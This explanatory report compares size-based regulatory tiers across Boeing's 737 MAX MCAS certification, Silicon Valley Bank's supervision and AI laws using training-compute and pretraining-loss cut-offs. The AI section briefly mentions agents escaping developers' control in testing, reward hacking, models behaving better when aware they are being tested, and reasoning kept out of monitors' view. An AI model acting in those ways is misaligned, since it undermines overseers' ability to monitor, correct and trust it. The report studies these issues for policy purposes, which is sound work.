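Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. Test pilots know which fault is coming, but airline pilots usually don't expect one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance and traced the three-second figure to a 1968 circular. It also cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

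Unlike someone rating a dam, Boeing could count on people to respond in time when it rated MCAS, and the FAA's guidance supported this.

### The 2016 redesign

Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it farther. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) gives the new limit as 2.5 degrees.

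MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. If the rate was the same in both versions, a single activation would have had these effects:

| | Original limit (0.6 degrees) | New limit (2.5 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| Movement after 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the original limit, the stabiliser stopped before the pilots were expected to respond, so a slow response to one activation allowed no extra movement. Under the new limit, the stabiliser would move more than twice as far if the crew took ten seconds to respond instead of four, so the assumption about reaction time mattered much more. However, the table overstates how much more dangerous the new version was, because a degree of movement matters less at low speed.

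The NTSB reports that Boeing re-evaluated the hazard with pilots in a simulator after the change and that the rating stayed the same. A revised 2016 assessment also concluded that the failure would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, according to The Columbian, but Boeing kept assuming a four-second reaction time.

Boeing did not update the formal safety assessment, which still covered an earlier version of the software that activated only at high speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the two later versions, including the one the FAA certified. Boeing saw no need for an update because it thought high speed was the critical case. It also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each before the next began.

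The inquiries' accounts of the simulator tests differ. Boeing told the NTSB that it had tested MCAS up to its maximum movement. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. The accounts may differ because the maximum was still 0.6 degrees when Boeing first rated the hazard.

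Boeing did not send the revised hazard assessment to the FAA. The FAA's test pilots knew about the extra power, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). One engineer, unaware of the change, recommended delegating the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing. Another official agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, believing it still worked as first designed. Boeing had mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff, but played down its significance.

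### Why Boeing could rely on one sensor

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software had no second reading to check it against.

The major rating made this design acceptable. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design. A hazardous rating would have required a fault tree, which should have shown that one bad sensor was enough to push the nose down. Boeing would then have had to show that this would happen less than once in 10 million flight hours, which would have been hard for a single sensor mounted outside the aircraft.

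A hazardous rating did not always have that effect, though. Boeing gave MCAS one outside the normal range of flight, where it put the chance of the aircraft being in those conditions at 1 in 1,000. It multiplied this by the chance of the failure:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

A failure chance of 1 in 10,000 was therefore good enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights, and that using it here was not standard practice. Boeing could not have relaxed the requirement in the same way for normal flight.

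Boeing studied combinations of sensor failures but looked only at the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a wrong reading. It had already rated that case catastrophic and extremely unlikely, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A single wrong reading had seemed less serious, and Boeing did not examine how MCAS would respond to it.

The rating allowed Boeing to use one sensor but did not require it to. Boeing's own design instructions prioritized removing a hazard or designing safeguards against it over relying on the pilots. In its review of the repaired aircraft, FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated activations as the second.

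### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake as a stall warning, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight. The crew countered nearly every activation but did not fully correct the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

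A different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft the day before. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to switch off the stabiliser's motor. The crew landed safely, but they did not mention in their maintenance report that they had switched off the motor.

The FAA responded in November by telling airlines how to recognise the failure and which checklist to use. In January 2019, nearly three years after Boeing decided on the change, the FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS. Several FAA engineers said they had not previously had complete information about the system. Managers were still reviewing the results on 10 March, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. That crew appears to have switched off the motor, but the nose was still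 trimmed too far down. They apparently turned the motor back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS activated again.

### Disagreement over what failed

The NTSB focused mainly on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. On all three flights, the pilots responded differently, and the NTSB thought that several simultaneous alarms had made the right procedure harder to identify. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, so the NTSB asked the FAA to review other airliners as well.

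The Joint Authorities Technical Review focused more on the certification process. It found that Boeing had spread information about MCAS across many documents and failed to update some. The panel believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The 2020 House committee report, which Democratic staff wrote, blamed faulty assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

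Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, criticised the rating and the design in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), but also identified failures by the airline. Their nine contributing factors included reliance on a single sensor and an incomplete maintenance report, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause, according to Flightradar24. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB disputed this, arguing that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

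Most of these explanations are compatible. The major rating depended on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within a few seconds, which proved false. Telling the FAA about the extra power would have helped only if somebody there had then questioned that assumption, which the FAA's own guidance supported. Boeing's finding about the ten-second limit would have been a good reason to question it, so the failure to share that document was especially serious. Even if the Ethiopian crew could have recovered, a rating that depends on a quick and correct response has to allow for crews who don't manage one.

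### Reforms since 2020

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high-angle event. The FAA recertified the aircraft in November 2020, and this time it checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the work, according to HSToday.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and the Act limits delegation until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

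Two months later, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the MAX. Its 14 recommendations therefore mostly concerned the process. One was that the FAA require manufacturers to report any change to a safety assessment, a requirement that would have covered the 2016 revision.

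By June 2026 the FAA had closed twelve of the fourteen recommendations, including that one. Closing a recommendation shows that the FAA acted on it, but not how well the new procedure works. In a later review, the inspector general found that the FAA was still writing some lessons from the recertification into its procedures. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, reports that another audit found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's 737 and 787 production. That audit covered how Boeing builds aircraft, not how it rates their systems.

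One of the two open recommendations asks the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule, which determines how much of a modified aircraft the manufacturer must reassess. In 2021, the FAA said it would need almost five years to agree on changes with foreign regulators.

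## Silicon Valley Bank's growth through the supervisory tiers

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, could track Silicon Valley Bank's growth because the bank reported its assets every quarter, whereas key staff at the FAA did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled in two years, which moved it into a stricter tier. It failed on 10 March 2023, before several of that tier's rules had taken effect.

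### How the Fed sorts banks

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, set stricter rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules cover capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), liquidity (cash and assets a bank can sell quickly) and stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe downturn. In 2018 Congress raised the general cut-off to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the rules from $100 billion upwards. The Fed did so in 2019, in a lighter form, and created four categories. American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* gives their boundaries, and the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019* (2026) compares their requirements:

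| Category | Banks it covers | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | The eight US banks that matter most to the global financial system | Category II's rules and extra capital |
| II | Assets of $700 billion, or $100 billion with over $75 billion of cross-border activity | Stress tests every year by both the Fed and the bank |
| III | Assets of $250 billion, or over $75 billion of certain other exposures | Fed stress test every year, the bank's own every two years |
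| IV | Assets of $100 billion to $250 billion | Fed stress test every two years, some liquidity rules |

Size also determines who supervises a bank. The Fed has separate groups for community banks (under $10 billion), regional banks ($10 billion to $100 billion) and large banks. The large-bank group took over at $50 billion until July 2018, when the Fed raised that boundary to $100 billion to match the new law.

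Silicon Valley Bank had about $50 billion in assets at the end of 2017. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), its examiners had started discussing the move to the large-bank group with its managers. After a change in the law raised the boundary for that group, the regional examiners kept the bank, and its managers made no plan for the stricter rules. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure estimates that raising the boundary delayed closer supervision by at least three years. Because the boundary rose as the bank approached it, the bank was still in the correct tier under the scheme's criteria.

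Two other features of the scheme add delay. A bank enters Category IV only when its average assets over four quarters reach $100 billion, so a brief spike does not trigger years of extra work. It then gets a transition period that varies by rule. Both features are reasonable for a typical bank. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) analysed a sample of US banks whose assets grew by an average of 7.7% a year. At that rate, a bank's assets double in about nine years.

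### Growth and the rules, date by date

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Investors put large sums into start-ups in 2020 and 2021, and the start-ups deposited much of that money at the bank. The table combines the inspector general's figures with the Federal Reserve's account of which rules applied when. Some figures are for the bank and some for its parent company, but the bank held more than 98% of the parent's assets.

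| Date | Assets | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost $70 billion | None. The bank had to meet ordinary capital minimums, but since 2018 it no longer had to run its own yearly stress test |
| December 2020 | $113 billion | None, because the four-quarter average had not reached the cut-off |
| June 2021 | About $161 billion | The average passed $100 billion and the bank entered Category IV, with the same capital minimums as before |
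| January 2022 | About $209 billion | Capital planning and monthly liquidity reports |
| July 2022 | About $211 billion | The bank's own liquidity stress tests every quarter, and a buffer of liquid assets based on them |
| March 2023 | About $212 billion | The bank failed |
| October 2023 | | Two standard liquidity ratios would have applied, at 70% of full strength |
| 2024 | | The Fed would have run its first stress test of the bank, and set a capital buffer from the results |

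If the 2019 figure is for the end of the year, assets grew from about $70 billion to $208.6 billion in 24 months. The doubling time was

24 / log₂(208.6 / 70) ≈ 15 months

In the lag formula, the averaging rule takes the place of the wait for a review. It cost about six months, from December 2020 to June 2021, and the liquidity rules took another 13 to arrive:

2^((6 + 13) / 15) ≈ 2.4

An average bank would have grown by about 12% in those 19 months. Silicon Valley Bank stopped growing in 2022, so it was a little over twice the cut-off when the liquidity rules took effect.

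By then the bank's size was no longer a good guide to its risk. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates went from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December. The bank's unrealised losses (the losses it would suffer if it sold the bonds) rose from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later, while its assets barely changed. About 94% of its deposits were also above the federal insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

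On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator then closed the bank. The federal deposit insurer later estimated its loss at about $16.1 billion.

### Supervision that did not grow with the bank

The inspector general's main finding was that regional supervision did not evolve as the bank grew. One Fed official said that the regional group treated a bank with $95 billion in assets the same as one with $10 billion. Examiners planned their work using a model the Fed had developed for community banks. Its recommended total for Silicon Valley Bank in 2020 was 3,920 hours, including 2,880 on credit and only 50 on liquidity. The examiners spent 6,872 hours, down from 7,919 in 2019. Some thought they had to accept the model's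 figures, and one person called them "a detrimental handcuff".

The pandemic reduced scrutiny further. The Fed paused on-site examinations of regional banks in 2020 and prioritized the riskiest banks. It considered Silicon Valley Bank low-risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants, and it cancelled five planned examinations.

The regional team gave the bank's liquidity the top grade every year until 2021. One of the team's standard measures treated most deposits as stable, although the bank's were large, uninsured and concentrated in one industry. This is a clear example of what Black and Baldwin call model myopia.

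### A gap between two teams

The Fed's review says the bank moved to the large-bank group in February 2021, while the inspector general dates the official move to June. The regional team kept working on the bank's annual ratings until July, and the new team was still forming.

The inspector general's second finding was that the Fed handled this move poorly. The bank's growth had made the move predictable, but supervisors did not want to appear to be imposing large-bank rules early. The San Francisco branch asked for 12 more staff in March 2021. The Fed's board in Washington approved six positions in May and another six, budgeted for 2022, in June. The team was not complete until August 2022, when the bank had $50 billion more in assets than when it officially moved. The Fed had no written instructions for the move because no other bank had gone from the regional to the large-bank group since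 the Dodd-Frank rules began. Staff described a "cliff effect", according to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision.

The new team soon found serious problems. In November 2021 it issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity, and it considered a lower rating for governance. But the regional team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier, which made it harder for the new team to act because officials doubted they had enough evidence to overturn that rating. The Fed delayed the new ratings by six months. The first downgrade came in August 2022, about 18 months after the earlier of the two dates for the move.

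The inspector general's third finding was that the new examiners concentrated on how managers controlled risk and paid too little attention to the bank's finances. Fed analysts warned about the bank's bond losses in June 2022, but the examiners scheduled a detailed review of interest-rate risk for May 2023, and the bank failed that March. The Fed trained community and regional examiners on rising rates in November 2022, but the inspector general found no similar training for the large-bank group. Examiners in the higher tier may therefore have been less prepared for the bank's most important risk than those in the lower tier.

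Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had opened seven of them by February 2021, all on technology, data or suppliers. Only one of the 31 was about interest-rate risk, and it dated from November 2022. The bank's overall rating was 3 on a scale where 5 is worst. By definition, a bank rated 3 is unlikely to fail. For 2022, Fed staff in Washington had rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised its handling of the bank's move between supervisory tiers.

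The Fed accepted the inspector general's recommendations. It promised guidance by the end of 2024 on when to form a new team and how the two groups should share information.

### Whether stricter tiers would have saved the bank

One can argue, with good evidence, that the tiers had little to do with the failure. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with a breach by changing the model's assumptions about deposits. That year they also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

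Supervisors also had powers they did not use. In early 2021 the regional team told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its technology, then dropped the idea because staff thought policymakers would not support it. After the August 2022 downgrade, the Fed began drafting another agreement but had not finished it when the bank failed. Staff said they had felt pressure for several years to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. That pressure came from the same policy shift that raised the cut-offs, but it was not part of the tiers.

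The Fed also calculated how the bank would have done under the pre-2019 rules. The most important of these was the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it could lose in a 30-day crisis. The old rules required the full ratio from banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure, and Silicon Valley Bank had reached the foreign exposure threshold in 2020. In February 2023 it would have had 83% of the liquid assets required, a shortfall of about $14 billion. It would have passed the weaker version due that October.

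An extra $14 billion would have covered only a tenth of the about $142 billion that customers tried to withdraw in two days. The old capital rules would have lowered the bank's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed. Those rules counted losses on bonds the bank might sell but not on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, where most of its losses were. A stress test might have missed the problem too. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates would fall.

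The old rules would have been more useful as a warning. The bank's full liquidity ratio was below 100% at the end of every month from March 2022, and the old rules would have made it publish the ratio every quarter, which might have forced its managers to change course a year before the run. But they might have kept foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the requirement, as the Fed's review acknowledges.

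That review attributes the failure to the bank's managers, slow supervisors and weaker rules, and says it is hard to tell from a single event how much responsibility each bears. Moving the bank to the large-bank group earlier would have given the new team up to three more years to learn about it. That might not have been enough, since the team missed the interest-rate problem even when fully staffed. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, has said that an outside analysis of the failure is being prepared, according to American Banker's *Bowman says capital changes will fuel small-business lending*.

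### Banks that stop just below a cut-off

Silicon Valley Bank grew past its cut-off, but many banks have avoided crossing theirs. The Dodd-Frank Act subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to a new consumer regulator, yearly stress tests and a cap on debit card fees. *Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), by New York Fed researchers, compared banks' quarterly assets in roughly the five years before and after the Act. Among observations between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%. It found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Banks just below the cut-off also became about half as likely to cross it and stay above it for a year (7%, down from 15%).

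Alvero and colleagues used bunching to estimate what the rules cost. A bank will shrink to avoid them only if it loses less profit by shrinking than it would by complying, so the largest bank willing to shrink reveals the cost. In their model, a bank that would naturally have e^x times the cut-off in assets loses this share of its profits by shrinking to the cut-off:

1 − (1 + x)e^(−x)

At the $10 billion cut-off, the largest bank willing to shrink would otherwise have had about $11 billion. That makes x about 0.095 and the loss about 0.4% of profits. The loss is small because a smaller bank can pay less for its deposits. The researchers estimate 0.41%, plus another 0.11% for the rules that began at $50 billion. Together these cost a $50 billion bank about $4.2 million a year, much less than the industry's own surveys suggest. The researchers found no bunching before the Act, or at $20 billion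 and $40 billion, so the banks were not just favouring round numbers. Even fairly cheap safeguards can cause avoidance if stopping just short of the cut-off costs little.

There is less evidence at the $50 billion cut-off. The New York Fed had too few banks there to draw a conclusion, but Alvero and colleagues found bunching. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the Act's cut-offs grew more slowly. The Cleveland Fed used data from 2016 to 2023 to study the removal of the $50 billion cut-off. It found that bunching there faded, while new bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion. Five banks still crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it.

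Holding back growth actually keeps a bank smaller, just as dividing a power plant actually changes the plant. The New York Fed suggests that discouraging banks from growing may be useful where a bank's failure could endanger the financial system, though that is not a concern at $10 billion.

### Raising the cut-offs again

A fixed dollar cut-off becomes stricter over time, because inflation and economic growth push banks across it even if their share of the economy stays the same. In January 2026 Bowman proposed tying the cut-offs to nominal GDP, the size of the economy unadjusted for inflation. Banking Dive reports that two House Republicans put forward legislation with the same aim. A Senate bill followed in September (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that the change would move five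 banks out of Category III and two below the large-bank line.

Reuters reported in September that the Fed was drafting higher cut-offs. According to an account of that report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (*美联储，酝酿大动作*, 2026), the $700 billion cut-off would rise to nearly $1 trillion, and the $100 billion cut-off would rise to about $150 billion for some requirements. Only Congress can change others, including the stress tests that begin at $100 billion. Banks say that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year. Critics of bank mergers fear that more mergers would reduce competition and increase risk to the financial system.

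On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Fed was still considering adjusting its cut-offs every five years. This would keep a bank in the same tier if it grew only as fast as the economy, but it would also give a fast-growing bank more time under the lighter rules. At Silicon Valley Bank's pace, raising a cut-off from $100 billion to $150 billion would delay the stricter requirements by about nine months, on top of the averaging and the transition periods.

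## AI laws that sort systems by training compute and declared use

A fixed cut-off in training compute tends to become looser over time because developers keep learning to train equally capable AI models with fewer operations, whereas inflation makes a fixed cut-off in dollars stricter. The European Union, California and New York all use compute cut-offs. The EU also sorts systems into separate tiers by purpose, and it lets companies decide whether some of their systems belong in the stricter tier.

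### The cut-offs in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets basic duties for developers of all general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the training-compute threshold or learning that they will reach it. They plan their computing in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. By comparison, the Fed's use of a four-quarter average delayed Silicon Valley Bank's move to a higher regulatory tier by about six months.

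A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the tier if the Commission disagrees. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the 10^25 threshold to the tier, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users. It can amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the Act sets no date for doing so.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set their training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI.

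| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Does later training count? | Yes, and so does making artificial training data | Yes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, since amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law |
| Who reviews the figure? | The Commission, when necessary | The Department of Technology, every year from January 2027 | A new state office reports yearly on the law |
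| Can the regulator add a model below the cut-off? | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and 3 × 10^25 on later improvements. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model exceeds California's threshold even though neither stage does so alone.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. The threshold exempts thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own use. But it doesn't account for a change's effect, and a company can weaken a model's safeguards with far less compute.

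### What California requires above the line

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies. The framework must also cover outside assessment, protection against theft, and risks from using models inside the company. The law itself does not define tiers of dangerous ability. Anthropic and other developers had already published thresholds of their own voluntarily.

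The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessment. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The law therefore sets a clear-cut criterion for which companies must have a framework but lets each company write its own scale. Power companies also wrote their own scales before NERC introduced its numerical criteria, but they did not have to publish them. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the approach on the grounds that AI companies have much of the relevant expertise and their disclosures will give governments evidence for better rules.

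The incentive to disclose is fairly weak because a violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 suggests why disclosure needs checking. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Two days later, the Governor of California proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout development (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading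 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Frontier models trained below 10^26

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates had typically been much higher.

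The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26 operations, and that one of them, Fable 5, used about 3 × 10^26. If so, SB 53 would still require Anthropic to have a framework, but the law's duties for individual models would not cover the company's smaller ones.

The law would not apply to a developer that never crossed the compute threshold. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan expects a company could stay at the frontier without crossing it as AI makes research more productive.

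Nothing in the disclosure shows that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation. Many of them used considerably less than 10^26, whereas a company avoiding the law would have had no reason to stop far below the line. A simpler explanation is that training has become more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different AI tests on a single scale, which let them compare models from different years. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability first takes 10^26 operations, then t years later it takes

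10^26 / 6^t

| Years later | Operations needed | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | Yes | At the line |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

A model with the same ability trained a year later would still be in the EU's stricter tier but well below the state cut-offs. One trained about 15 months later would also fall below the EU's cut-off. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, that would take about 25 months.

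These figures are averages, and the compute needed for some abilities may fall at a different rate. The calculation also holds the ability fixed, while developers usually use part of the compute they save to make a better model. The newest and most capable models may therefore stay above a cut-off for longer than the table suggests, while models as capable as last year's best fall below it.

Anthropic has wanted the cut-off for large developers lowered to 10^25 operations since June 2026, 机器之心 reports. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction would offset 15 months of gains. California's first review is due by 1 January 2027, but the department conducting it can only recommend a new figure. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after about another sixfold improvement in efficiency.

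### Compute as a first filter

The basis for compute cut-offs was already in doubt before Anthropic's disclosure. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that many laws are based on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Compute cut-offs are measured in training operations, so they leave out the computation used for this reasoning.

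There is still a good case for using training compute to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer knows how much compute a model will use before it knows what the model can do, and calculating the amount takes little judgment. A compute threshold also exempts most companies and universities, which can't afford to train models large enough to reach it. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments.

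A compute threshold can work as a first filter even if it misses some models, as long as a regulator can add them. The European Commission can designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations, but it has to learn about them in time. SB 53 gives California regulators no such power, so an out-of-date threshold matters more there. Regulators also need access to developers' records, because the public estimates of Anthropic's compute were wrong.

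### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

If compute is a poor guide to ability, a regulator might measure what the training achieved instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The loss is the average of

−log(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69.

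Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss summarises many abilities in one number, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. They could therefore use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

A limit on training might matter soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, roughly seven times faster than before. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model stood at 0.732 in November, and at the recent pace OpenAI would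 get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Anthropic compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on its own version of an index of general ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
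|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, also scores o3 higher (147 against 137), so o3's higher ranking does not depend on Anthropic's version. Compute cut-offs do better in one respect, because the laws count the operations used for reinforcement learning.

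Kaplan also argues that developers could very easily game a limit on pretraining loss. They could change the last steps of pretraining to make the model slightly worse at predicting text, then make up the difference with reinforcement learning. Customers would not notice, because they pay for the finished model. In the incentive inequality, the saving would be large, and only the chance of getting caught would deter developers. Making a finished model look weaker on ability tests is harder, since the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the scores.

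Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could game a limit on perplexity. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have an infinite loss, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new training method was gaming or honest research. Comparing companies is also difficult, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve this comparison problem fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

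Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. A badly designed reward can train a model to maximize the reward instead of doing what its developers want. As evidence, he gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through the same later training. The scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

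This is weak support for the claim. As Kaplan acknowledges, the largest model may have behaved better because it was also the most aware that it was being tested. The comparison also does not show what happens when a developer holds pretraining fixed and adds more reinforcement learning, which is what a limit would encourage. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because such models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

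Kaplan would combine loss with an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. Larsen and colleagues agree that a loss limit is incomplete, and worry that companies would save better training methods and use them all at once when the limit ended. They still support the limit because it would slow development now and companies could improve the standard later.

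### The EU's tiers by use

The AI Act's other scheme rates a system by its purpose. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones. Other uses are subject only to transparency rules or to no new duties. A company could therefore build a chatbot on a model in the systemic-risk tier and still have no high-risk duties, while a simple program that ranks job applicants could be high-risk.

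High-risk systems include safety parts of some regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems with listed uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. For most listed uses, the provider carries out the required conformity assessment itself.

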